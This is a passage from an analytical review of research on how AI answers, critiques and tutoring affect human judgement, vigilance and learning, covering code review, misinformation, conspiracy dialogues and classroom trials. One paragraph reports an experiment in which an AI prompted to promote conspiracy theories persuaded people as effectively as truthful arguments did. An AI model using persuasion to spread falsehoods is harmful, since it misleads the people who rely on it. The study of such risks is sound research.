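The 80% figure overstates the effect. For every 100 puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, people consulted it on about 53 and accepted its answer on about 42. But they solved only 14 fewer than people working alone. If a wrong answer rarely leads anyone to the right one, people would have gotten about 28 of those 42 wrong anyway, often with the same tempting answer, so only the other 14 count as overreliance.

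People in the experiment weren't told which answers were right, so their trust in the chatbot must have come mostly from elsewhere. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, and those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle, which left less time to check the chatbot's answers. If people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit, those with the time limit should have accepted wrong answers more often. The limit lowered accuracy, but people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it. Perhaps few people were checking much even without the limit.

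In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. Everyone also attempted one puzzle without the chatbot.

| Shaw and Nave, third experiment | Right without AI | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
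| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People who consulted the chatbot rejected 42% of its wrong answers when they received payment and feedback, up from 20%. Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduces cognitive surrender but does not eliminate it.

The first column of the table complicates that conclusion. Payment and feedback raised accuracy by 22 points when people worked without the AI and by 15 points when the AI misled them. Compared with working alone, getting a wrong answer from the AI lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the unpaid group and about 19 in the paid group. So people who received payment and feedback thought harder about everything, but the AI's wrong answers still reduced their accuracy at least as much as the unpaid group's. The unaided figures come from one puzzle per person, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

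The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. This matters because many people who use AI at work have something at stake, but few find out within seconds whether they were right.

### What people infer when a critic finds nothing

Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave answers, whereas a critic raises objections that people can check. This should protect people somewhat against commission errors. For instance, programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments deleted many of them.

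Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people in conversation draw inferences from what the other party leaves unsaid. This may help explain omission errors, in which people miss problems that an aid didn't flag. Someone who gets five comments on the second page of a draft and none on the third may well conclude that the third page is fine.

That inference is partly right, but how far to trust it depends on how many flaws the critic catches. Suppose 10 of a document's 100 paragraphs contain a flaw. If a critic finds 8 of them and raises no false alarms, 2 of the 92 unflagged paragraphs are flawed, or about 2%. With the figures from the programming example, that is too few to make it worth spending two minutes on each. If the critic finds only 4, the 96 unflagged paragraphs include 6 flawed ones, or about 6%, which is enough to make a check worth 3 minutes. Readers can't tell which case they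 are in by looking at an unflagged paragraph.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested what reviewers do in this position. They planted issues in small programs, from duplicated code to faulty logic, and analysed 72 reviews of those programs by 29 developers. Developers started from scratch in a third of the reviews and from a review by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4) in another third. In the rest, they started from a list that the researchers had written to include every planted issue and presented as AI output.

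ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted issues on average. ChatGPT reported no problems in a Python stopwatch program that had four planted issues. In another program, it missed that the code used base 8 instead of base 16 to convert numbers to hexadecimal.

Developers who started with ChatGPT's comments kept 89% of them on average. Their finished reviews contained a median of 50% of the planted issues, the same as for developers who started from scratch. If the first group had searched as thoroughly as the second and found half of the issues ChatGPT missed, they would have reached about 71%. Less thorough searching may not explain the whole shortfall, since issues that are hard for ChatGPT to find may be hard for people too.

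The comments suggest that the developers' attention also shifted. A typical review covered about as many lines of code with ChatGPT's help as without it, but developers with help tended to comment on the lines ChatGPT had picked out. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers who started from scratch. In one Java program, three developers working from scratch raised eight issues in places that only one of them had mentioned, while three who started from ChatGPT's review raised only three. A second reviewer helps mainly by looking where the first one didn't, and much of that benefit is lost if both start from the same AI review.

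These developers weren't trying to save effort. Reviews took an average of 56 minutes with ChatGPT and 42 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Tufano and colleagues think that reading and double-checking the AI's comments used up any time it might have saved.

Comments show only roughly where a developer looked, because they can read an unflagged function carefully and have nothing to say about it. Eye tracking would be better evidence. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) cites an earlier eye-tracking experiment on a related case, in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests when the code was labeled as machine-generated.

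The experiment was also small, with 24 reviews in each group, and Tufano and colleagues warn that it may have missed real differences. Their statistical estimates are consistent with ChatGPT's review either halving or doubling a developer's odds of finding a planted issue. The shift in where people commented is more informative than the lack of a clear difference in how much they found.

Evidence from ordinary work is more reassuring, though less direct. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) followed developers whose company introduced an AI reviewer. The number of human comments on each proposed code change didn't fall significantly. This suggests the reviewers didn't leave the job to the AI, but a count of comments can't show whether they had stopped checking code the AI hadn't commented on.

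Direct evidence is still scarce. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) based its warning about over-trust in AI reviews on one industrial study and a controlled experiment with the same findings as Tufano and colleagues'. AI reviewers have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so it is now more reasonable to skip what they don't flag.

The complete list in Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of what happens with a very good critic. Developers kept nearly everything on it, so their reviews usually contained all of the planted issues, and they added an average of 5.6 issues of their own. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review added about 4.7, although it had missed more than half of the planted issues. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT's reviews were longer, which left fewer minor points to add. But there is no sign that developers searched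 harder when the AI had missed more, and they could not have known from either list that they needed to.

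## What happens to unaided judgement after weeks of AI argument?

If people check less when an AI is usually right, they should judge new things less accurately once the AI is gone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested this over a month in which people repeatedly argued with a chatbot about whether news items were real. The study comes closest to a direct test of how AI critique affects lasting skill. It is easy to misread because it measured accuracy in three situations and the result was different in each.

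### A month of arguing about the news

Each item in the study was a headline with a picture, either taken from real reporting or generated by AI. Participants attended three sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each, they first judged four items alone, two real and two fake, and said how confident they were. They then discussed the same four items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, for up to nine exchanges an item, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items without the AI.

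The chatbot could search the web and was instructed to persuade people of the correct answer. It argued with those who had judged an item wrongly and supported those who had judged it correctly. It therefore acted as a critic of people's judgements, but it often revealed its own verdict at the start.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Same items, with the AI against alone (average of three sessions) | +21.3 |
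| New items just after AI use, week 4 against week 0 | −15.3 |
| Items judged before AI use, week 4 against week 0 | −6.8 (95% confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7) |

People's accuracy rose with the AI by 22 percentage points in week 0, 15 in week 2 and 26 in week 4. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right one kept it in 99%. These figures imply that people working alone were right a little under three-quarters of the time.

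It is unsurprising that the chatbot helped, because the researchers had removed the six of their original 55 items that their system got wrong. People were therefore arguing with an AI that had the right answer to every remaining item, and the 21-point gain shows that they generally believed it.

### Just after the AI, and two weeks after it

The paper's warning that AI may "ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities" is based on the fall in the table's second row. Accuracy on fake items dropped by about 13 points per fortnight, or 26 over the month, while accuracy on real items barely changed.

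But people took this test at the end of a 40-minute session, after as many as 36 exchanges with a chatbot. Tiredness could explain a low score, though it would have to get worse from session to session to explain a falling one. That is plausible for people doing the same task for the third time for a flat $8 a session. Short-term dependence could also lower scores, because someone who has just been given four answers may not start looking hard again when the fifth item comes without help. Neither would mean that the person had lost a skill, and both could wear off by the next morning.

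The baseline for this comparison is also a problem, because people took the week 0 test just after their first conversations with the chatbot. If those conversations briefly made them more alert to fakes, and later ones didn't, their scores would fall even if they were no worse at spotting fakes than before they used the chatbot.

Accuracy before AI use is the better measure of lasting skill, because the week 4 test came two weeks after people's last conversation with the chatbot and the baseline was taken before they had used it. By week 4, this accuracy had fallen 6.8 points below baseline, though the drop could be due to chance (p = .127). In week 2 it had been 3.4 points above baseline, which could also be chance.

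This result is fairly good evidence that people did not become much better at judging news alone after two sessions of argument with an accurate and well-informed critic. A gain of more than a couple of points is very unlikely. The result is much weaker evidence that they were unharmed, because the confidence interval extends to a loss of 15.3 points, as big as the fall measured just after AI use.

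Rani and colleagues think the steeper fall just after AI use came at least partly from dependence or fatigue, with some recovery between sessions. That makes sense if the two falls really differ. They differ by 8.5 points, but a rough calculation from the published figures, treating the falls as independent, gives a standard error of about 6 points. Differences of that size often arise by chance. The month may have done no lasting damage, or it may have done some that the first test of each session was too imprecise to detect.

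### The missing group

The study had no group that attended the same sessions without AI, as the researchers acknowledge. Every participant used the chatbot, so something else that changed over the month could have caused the falls.

Boredom might explain the fall in accuracy, and so might differences between the items. One fake was a picture of the World Economic Forum with a caption about the wealthy meeting to discuss further exploitation of the financial system, wording that a news agency would be unlikely to use. Another reported clashes in San Francisco over a legal challenge to California's ban on same-sex marriage, which sounds like ordinary news. If people happened to see more fakes of the second kind in week 4, their accuracy would fall even if nothing about them had changed. The analysis adjusted for differences between people but not between items, and the pool had only 49 items.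 Each person judged four new items per test, so a fall of 15.3 points amounts to about 0.6 of an item per person.

The pattern of errors has more than one possible explanation. If people had simply become more trusting, they would have called more items real and so should have got more of the real ones right, but that didn't clearly happen. They may have become worse at telling real from fake, or the fakes may have become harder to spot.

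Without a comparison group, it is uncertain whether the AI improved or worsened unaided judgement. Such a group might also have improved with practice, which would have made the AI look worse.

Of 105 recruits, 28 left before the end, and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks. They compared the same 67 people throughout, from week 0 to week 4, so the falls can't come from good judges leaving. Losing more than a third of the sample does limit who the results describe, since people who complete three long sessions for small sums may be unusually patient or unusually short of money.

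The test may also have missed some of what people learned. In a pilot, the chatbot judged every item correctly when it could search the web, but only 43% without search. Its arguments therefore often rested on what it had looked up. One participant doubted a picture of voters in a village in Kyrgyzstan because it showed soldiers. The chatbot replied that the New York Times had reported the vote, and the participant became certain the item was real.

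The natural lesson from such a conversation is to check whether anyone else has reported the story. This is excellent advice, but it helps little on a test that presents a headline and a picture and asks for a verdict. One participant said in week 0 that the AI had taught them nothing, and in week 4 that it had taught them to compare many credible sources. Rani and colleagues put this person among the 27% whose confidence in the AI grew over the month, and describe that group as feeling more able while getting worse. That may be true, but some of them may have learned a habit that the test gave them no chance to use.

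### Guiding questions and early answers

Rani and colleagues also had a language model label each conversation for 21 tactics, such as asking a guiding question or suggesting a source check. They then calculated the correlation between each tactic and accuracy on fake items, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relation.

Guiding questions were associated with higher accuracy before AI use (0.46) and just after it (0.29), but with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (−0.18, which could easily be chance). Giving the answer at the start was associated with lower accuracy before AI use (−0.31). The researchers suggest that questions slow people down at the time but help them learn, while immediate answers leave them with nothing to work out.

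That fits the offloading view, but the correlations can't establish it because the tactics weren't assigned at random. The chatbot tailored its replies to each person and had information about whether that person's answer was right. It may have been more likely to state the truth immediately to somebody who was confidently wrong. In that case, poor judgement would cause the early answer and produce the same correlation.

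Some of the "before" accuracy was also measured in week 0, before people had had any conversation that could affect them. A link between guiding questions and that accuracy may exist partly because good judges give replies that invite further questions.

The sample is also small, as the published percentages imply that each correlation rests on 48 cases. With 21 tactics and three measures of accuracy, there were up to 63 correlations, and about three of them would look significant by chance alone. The correlation between guiding questions and accuracy just after AI use barely passed the usual threshold for significance (p = .047). This result is a good reason to run an experiment that randomly assigns people to receive questions or answers.

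The other evidence of growing dependence is even weaker. Phrases of agreement with the AI rose from 21% to 28.5% over the month, but the list of phrases included "yes" and "ok", which people also type when they want to move on. The researchers also sorted participants into five types according to how their written comments changed. They illustrated both the "growing skeptics" and the "dependency developers" with the same remark from one participant, P48, about having been "fairly passive" while the AI checked the stories.

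### A belief can last without the skill

Part of the chatbot's instructions came from a famous experiment with a much more encouraging result. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation in which the AI argued against their particular reasons, while others talked to it about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs. The conversations took about eight minutes.

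Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% among people who had argued about it and hardly changed in the comparison group. The researchers followed up with participants from the first of their two experiments after ten days and again after two months, and found no significant rebound.

The finding looks solid, although the journal *Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper. According to Meagan Phelan's notice, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 they released corrected files, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 but left the conclusions unchanged. *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots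 help debunk conspiracy theories*, an article in Retraction Watch, quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan as saying that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

The two teams measured different things, so this finding doesn't conflict with what Rani and colleagues found. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) illustrates the difference with an advertisement claiming that a sports drink improves the performance of people who rarely exercise, when the only trial studied trained athletes. A person might remember that this trial doesn't support the claim about the drink, or they might learn to ask, of any claim, whether the people in the study resemble the people the claim is about. Only the second lesson also applies to claims about other products, such as reading apps and blood-pressure pills.

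Two months later, Costello and colleagues asked people about the same theory they had discussed. Someone who remembers that jet fuel doesn't have to melt steel to weaken it can stay unconvinced by one theory about the September 11 attacks indefinitely without getting better at judging other theories. Similarly, the debate judges could remember what they learned about supersonic airliners without getting better at judging other topics.

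One result hints at a broader effect. Participants in the first experiment also rated 15 well-known false conspiracy theories. In the original analysis, belief in the theories they hadn't discussed fell by about 3 points out of 100 after the argument and rose by about 1.6 in the comparison group, and some of the reduction remained two months later. But people had rated the same theories before the conversation, and all 15 were false, so general suspicion would have been enough to lower the ratings. People with better judgement would still accept true conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments on unwitting people.

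Only 1.2% of participants had named a true conspiracy as the one they believed, and the AI didn't significantly reduce their belief. This is reassuring about the AI, but it is weak evidence about the participants' own judgement, because the group was so small and the AI decided what to argue.

Later work makes it still less likely that these conversations succeed by exercising people's reasoning. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The effect persisted when they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or halved the length of the AI's replies. It persisted even when they replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's reasons. Only making the AI persuade without facts or arguments weakened it substantially.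 The effect seems to come from good counterevidence, which people have to take in but don't have to practise finding.

A more troubling experiment suggests that AI can change people's beliefs without improving their judgement. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of argument changed beliefs, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. If talking to the AI had made people better judges of evidence, the arguments for the conspiracy theory should have been clearly less persuasive. People even rated the AI as more informative when it was promoting the theory. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead, but that safeguard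 restricts the AI rather than improving people's judgement.

### A follow-up with comparison groups

In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) supply much of what the month-long study lacked. They divided 961 people into four groups and tested them immediately and again ten days later, without the AI. One group used an AI fact-checker that gave a verdict with its evidence. A second used a version that led people through the evidence and left the verdict to them. A third got instructions for checking claims and did all the searching themselves, and a fourth read unrelated news.

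The later test mixed claims from the first session with new ones. People's answers on the old claims show whether a correction lasted, though they are hard to interpret because people tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. The new claims test whether people had learned how to check.

In the first session, both AI groups improved most, by about one standard deviation more than people who read unrelated news, a large effect. Ten days later, on the new claims, the AI groups were indistinguishable from the news readers. The people who had searched for themselves still had a large advantage.

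In terms of the ideal experiment from the beginning of this report, people who practised with AI did as well as people who didn't practise, and worse than people who practised without it. That counts against the hope that people learn a critic's methods by watching it work. Nor does it support the fear that a critic leaves people worse off, at least after one session. The month-long study was worrying because people used AI repeatedly, which Churina and colleagues didn't test.

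Churina and colleagues' most striking result is also their least secure, because they added the self-search group in a second phase, after randomising people to the two AI groups and the news group together. The self-search group may therefore have differed from the rest in ways unrelated to searching. The result is also surprising given earlier research they cite, in which asking people to search online about false claims made them believe those claims more. Similarly, Recchia and colleagues' freelancers became surer of an AI's wrong answers after 20 minutes of their own research. A new experiment that randomised all four groups at once would be worth running.

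The skill of judging new claims may still be teachable, even though the AI groups didn't improve at it. Trattner reviews attempts to help people resist false claims and finds that the benefits of corrections, warnings and media-literacy training faded within weeks or months wherever researchers had checked. The exception was a set of rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, taught in school lessons or through a podcast, which still helped people a year later. Those people were taught the rules directly, whereas the chatbots in these experiments argued about one claim at a time and left people to work out what the arguments had in common.

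## Does it matter whether AI gives answers or comments, and when?

People who let an AI check claims for them seemed to learn less about checking than people who did their own searching. If doing the work builds the skill, then how much of the work the AI does should matter, and so should whether it joins in before or after the person has tried. Researchers have tested both, but mostly with AI that gave general help with fractions, reading, essays and code, not with AI critics. The results are still relevant to critics, because a critic usually comments on work a person has already done and leaves that person to fix it.

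### Ten minutes with an AI that gives answers

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu and colleagues ran three randomised online experiments with 1,222 people. In each, some people worked on a set of problems with a chatbot that gave complete answers on request, and the rest worked without it. After about ten minutes, the chatbot group lost access, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

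| Experiment | Task | Final score after losing the AI | Final score with no AI at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| 2 | Fractions | 71% | 77% |
| 3 | Reading | 76% | 89% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is badly inflated. Liu and colleagues dropped people who got the opening problems wrong, but the AI group could use the chatbot on those problems. In *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You “Lazy And Dumb”?* (Health Nerd, 2026), Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz points out that this removed 25% of the group without AI but only 3% of the AI group, and he calls the experiment "entirely useless".

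A rough calculation suggests that he is nearly right. Suppose the two groups were equally good at fractions, and 25 of every 100 people in each would have failed the opening problems without AI. The group without AI lost all 25, while the AI group lost 3 and kept the other 22. If those 22 solved a fifth of the final problems, the remaining 75 must have scored about 68%, which reduces the gap from 17 points to 6. If the 22 solved none, the gap disappears.

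The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on three simple problems before the chatbot appeared. The comparison group got a panel of worked examples that disappeared before the final test, so both groups lost a source of help. This time the gap was six points, and the AI group was not significantly more likely to skip problems.

By chance, the AI group started out slightly weaker, with 41% solving all three opening problems compared with 46% of the others. That doesn't explain the gap, because among people who had solved all three, those who had used the AI scored 78% on the final test, compared with 85% for the others (p = .03).

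The reading experiment is the most relevant to critical thinking. Each problem had two short texts that disagreed and a multiple-choice question about how one side would respond to the other. In one problem, a team of anthropologists argues from chemical traces in old bones that people in two river valleys relied heavily on maize by about 500 CE. Two archaeologists reply that eating sea fish could leave the same traces. The right answer is that the archaeologists would find the conclusion questionable because the evidence fits several explanations.

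Liu and colleagues analysed the results of 168 people in this experiment. Those who had used the AI (this time GPT-5) scored 13 points lower on the final problems than those who had worked alone, and skipped 8% of the problems, compared with 1%.

### Less skill or less effort?

Two explanations fit this result better than deskilling, since ten minutes is too short to lose a skill like reading. People who got answers from the chatbot had less practice than people who worked the problems out, and one of the final fraction problems had even come up during practice. Or the chatbot users may have stopped trying once it was gone.

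Meyerowitz-Katz favours the second explanation. He argues that skipped questions, which counted as wrong, account for almost all of the effect in the reading experiment, and that people who answered did about equally well in both groups.

The published figures don't support this. The AI group skipped 7 percentage points more questions than the others. Even if it had answered all of those correctly, its score would have risen only from 76% to 83%, still 6 points below the others. In the second fraction experiment, skipping could explain about 3 points of the 6-point gap.

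But people can also give up without skipping. The two texts in a reading problem take most of a minute to read. Only answers given within five seconds counted as skips, so a guess after ten seconds counted as a real attempt. So Meyerowitz-Katz may be right about effort, even though his arithmetic doesn't show it.

The flat payment makes this more likely, because both groups were told that their pay did not depend on how many answers they got right. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, feedback and payment for correct answers made people more accurate even without AI. If a similar payment closed the gap in Liu and colleagues' experiments, it would show that people who had used the chatbot could still do the problems but hadn't felt like it.

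Meyerowitz-Katz also suspects that the comparison groups cheated. People paid about $3 to work alone could have kept ChatGPT open in another window, while those who lost the official chatbot may not have bothered to open their own. This doesn't fit the fraction experiments well, because people with the chatbot did better during practice than people without it, and heavy cheating should have removed that advantage. In the reading experiment, the two groups scored much the same until the chatbot was removed, so cheating is harder to rule out there.

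Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why effort might fall. An AI that answers in seconds may change people's idea of how long a problem should take, which makes working without it feel slow. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, and if either is right, the effect should grow with use. None of the experiments tested these ideas or measured whether effort had recovered an hour later.

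In the version of the paper that Meyerowitz-Katz criticised, Liu and colleagues inferred possible long-term effects from what they called "measurable erosion" after brief use. They are more careful in the October 2026 version, where they make the warning conditional on their findings holding over longer periods. They also leave open whether an AI that gave hints or asked questions, instead of supplying answers, would avoid the loss of effort.

 

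### Hints or answers

In the second fraction experiment, people could use the chatbot however they liked, and their unaided scores varied widely with how they used it. Those who asked for answers scored 65%, while those who asked for hints scored 76%, almost the same as people with no AI. This gap may reflect how good people already were at fractions, rather than harm from getting answers instead of hints. People in the AI group who ignored the chatbot scored 89% without its help, so they were presumably good at fractions already, and those who asked for answers may just as well have been bad at them.

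People who asked for answers also did worse on the final test than on their own opening problems, but the chatbot may not be the cause. The opening problems each took one step, such as 2/3 × 1/2, while two of the three final problems took several. People who were weak at fractions would probably have dropped more than others whatever they did in between.

Random assignment avoids this problem. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), written by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford for AI Hub for Education, looked for studies that used random assignment or a good substitute. By June 2026, the team's repository held 1,686 papers on AI in education, and they had found 52 that met their standard for showing cause and effect.

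One of these is a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. The students practised maths in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. Some used an ordinary version of GPT-4, and others used a tutoring version that withheld answers and gave hints based on teachers' guidance. The ordinary version raised students' marks during practice, but those students then scored 17% lower on exams without AI. According to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), the tutoring version largely removed this harm.

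The hints brought students roughly back to where they would have been with no AI, which is reassuring but isn't a gain. The trial can't show that withholding answers caused this, because the tutoring version also included the teachers' guidance.

Cao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a newer trial that gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Some students got the correct answer and an explanation straight away, and others got encouragement and hints first. Those who got immediate answers did better on the test afterwards.

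One possible reason is that the AI in Cao and colleagues' trial gave answers as feedback, after students had made an attempt. A student who has just got something wrong can compare the right answer with their own. In the Turkish trial, students with the ordinary chatbot could ask for the answer before thinking about the problem. Walker and colleagues suggest instead that the quality of the hints matters more than whether a tool gives them. The hints in the Turkish trial drew on what teachers knew about the problems, while those in Cao and colleagues' trial came from the AI.

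Hints also take time. In a trial with 6,997 American middle-school students, Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared a maths practice program with and without an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. Students with the tutor worked more slowly, got through fewer questions, and overall did no better on a delayed test than students without it.

Experiments with programmers are mostly small. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly gave some programmers an AI assistant while they learned an unfamiliar code library. Those programmers then scored lower on a quiz about the library than the ones who had learned it without AI. Within the AI group, people who used the assistant to build their understanding did better than people who left the coding to it, but again they had chosen how to use it.

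Gardella and colleagues (2026) had 22 programmers work with either GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, or a human partner, and then repeat the tasks alone about a week later. Performance fell more after working with Copilot than after working with a human partner. Because a human partner also does part of the work, this result would be important if it held up in a larger group.

### AI first or AI last

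*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested timing with a task much closer to everyday critical thinking. The 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept an offer from a company that had contaminated the local water. The company would deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had to write an essay justifying their decision.

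Participants had seven documents to work from, including a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of how far to trust a document, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors.

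Participants had either 10 minutes, which felt rushed, or 30, which didn't. Some could use a chatbot that had read all the documents, but only for the first third of the time. Others had it for the last third, the whole time, or not at all.

| Average essay score | AI first | AI throughout | AI last | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

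The best time to have access to the AI depended on how much time people had (p < .001). With 10 minutes, people who had it from the start did better than those who got it at the end, but not reliably better than those who never had it. With 30 minutes, the order reversed.

Zhi and colleagues write in their summary that early access impaired performance when people had enough time. Their planned pairwise tests found no reliable difference in essay scores at 30 minutes. The pooled results support their claim better. People who started with the AI averaged about 1.2 points less than people who started alone, a difference of nearly three standard errors by a rough calculation from the published figures. The harm is probably real, but confirming it would take a study designed to test that comparison.

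The most informative comparison is between people who got the chatbot first and people who got it last. With 30 minutes in total, both groups had 10 minutes with the chatbot and 20 without it, so only the order differed. Those who got it last made 1.8 more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them than people who also got it last but had only 10 minutes in total. For those who got it first, the extra time added only 0.3, so they seem to have gained little from their 20 minutes of thinking for themselves.

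Most of them had used the chatbot to summarise documents and check facts, not to write the essay. Zhi and colleagues suspect that even this settled people's view of what was important, so they didn't look much further. People with constant access opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without AI.

People with constant access also remembered less. When Zhi and colleagues asked participants to summarise the seven documents from memory, those who had the AI for the full 30 minutes scored 2.0, and those without it scored 3.0.

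This evidence is stronger than that from a much more famous experiment on memory and AI. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Afterwards, 83% of the ChatGPT users couldn't quote from their own essay, compared with 11% of the others. But the study had only 55 participants in three groups, and just 18 came back for the session in which people swapped tools, which is the part that bears on lasting effects. It's also unsurprising that people couldn't recall sentences ChatGPT wrote, and reduced brain activity during an easier task isn't a sign of damage.

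### Why late help resembles critique

Using the AI last is a lot like asking for critique of a finished draft. By then people have read the evidence, taken a position and written down their reasons, so they can compare the AI's response with their own view. The AI is then mainly useful for supplying what they missed.

There is some sign that this happened. Given 30 minutes, people who got the AI last made as many arguments as people without it, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of them had argued only against the company's offer before they got the chatbot, and then added an average of 2.2 arguments for the offer. One had already decided and written the essay, then asked the chatbot whether the city should accept the offer. The chatbot listed pros and cons, and the writer added the pros to the final version.

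The new arguments went in with much the same wording, though. Counting the arguments on each side doesn't show whether the writer weighed the new ones or just pasted in a paragraph for balance. People could also ask Zhi and colleagues' chatbot for anything, not just criticism. In the group with late access, the most common use, by 31%, was to get reassurance about arguments they had already made.

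Late help also has to leave enough time to use it. When participants had 10 minutes in total and got access to the chatbot with just over three left, 38% made little or no use of it. AI comments on a draft may likewise be no help if they come five minutes before the deadline.

The economist David Deming (2026) concludes from studies like these, in *The education of an AI skeptic*, that AI can be an excellent tutor and critic for people who do their own thinking first. Thinking first is good advice on the whole, but the evidence in Walker and colleagues' review is mixed. In one German trial, 334 university students studied economics for 25 minutes, and those who had to wait ten minutes for a chatbot did worse than those who had it immediately. People learning new material may not yet know enough to think it through on their own.

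In the trial most relevant to critique, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 97 graduate students to write debugging hints, which meant finding the errors in a program and pointing towards a fix. Some worked alone, some could see an AI's hints whenever they liked, and some saw them only after submitting their own. Students who saw the AI's hints afterwards then wrote better ones, identified errors better and included less irrelevant detail. But the three groups didn't differ significantly on the test of what they had learned.

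### Comments on finished work

Other trials in the review tested feedback on people's own writing. Lu and colleagues (2026) had teaching assistants mark the essays of 354 economics students, and gave some of the assistants comments suggested by AI. Those assistants gave nearly twice as much feedback, and their students' revised essays were better, but their students did not do significantly better than the rest on a later test.

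Meyer and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4's comments with teachers' comments on the English essays of 391 German students. They found no significant difference in the students' revisions or in their next piece of writing. This result might be encouraging for schools that can't afford much teacher feedback, but it doesn't show how much students learned from either kind.

The most encouraging result comes from a trial with 90 Taiwanese high-school students. Kao and colleagues (2025) gave some students ChatGPT's Study Mode, which asks guiding questions and comments on the replies. Others got feedback from classmates or no extra help. The Study Mode group scored highest on argumentation and critical thinking. The trial was small, and students received the questions and comments together, so we can't tell which helped. Researchers who build AI critics to strengthen critical thinking have tried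 to separate the two.

None of these trials shows that a benefit lasts. The gains that Walker and colleagues traced in later tests had lasted three days to a week. In the longest follow-up they describe, Barcaui (2025), Brazilian business students who had prepared a presentation with ChatGPT did worse on a surprise test at 45 days than students who had used ordinary sources. But the ChatGPT group had spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the other group, so less study time may explain the result.

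Across the review, AI looked more promising when students used it to understand something than when they used it to produce work, though neither use consistently helped or harmed. In the Education Week article *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Schwartz (2026) stresses that almost all the findings came with caveats.

Deming is more optimistic. Of 75 studies he read, 49 were broadly positive. He argues that publication bias isn't a serious problem, because almost the same share of the studies with plans registered in advance were positive (9 of 14). With only 14 studies, though, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 87%. Pooled results in this field also call for caution. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit that found serious flaws in the meta-analyses.

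### What people chose for themselves

The evidence is strongest where researchers randomly assigned the help people got, but some of the most quotable findings come from comparing people who chose to use the same AI in different ways.

| Comparison | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or no chatbot (Liu and colleagues, experiment 2) | Researchers | 71% against 77% just after losing it |
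| Asking for answers or for hints (same experiment) | Participants | 65% against 76% |
| Ordinary or tutoring version of GPT-4 (Bastani and colleagues) | Researchers | Exam scores fell 17% with the ordinary version, and the tutoring version largely prevented this |
| Immediate answers or hints first (Cao and colleagues) | Researchers | Immediate answers did better |
| AI first or last, with 30 minutes (Zhi and colleagues) | Researchers | 4.5 against 5.8, not reliable as a single comparison |
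| Using AI for explanations or for drafting (Contractor and Reyes) | Participants | Gains lasted better with explanations |

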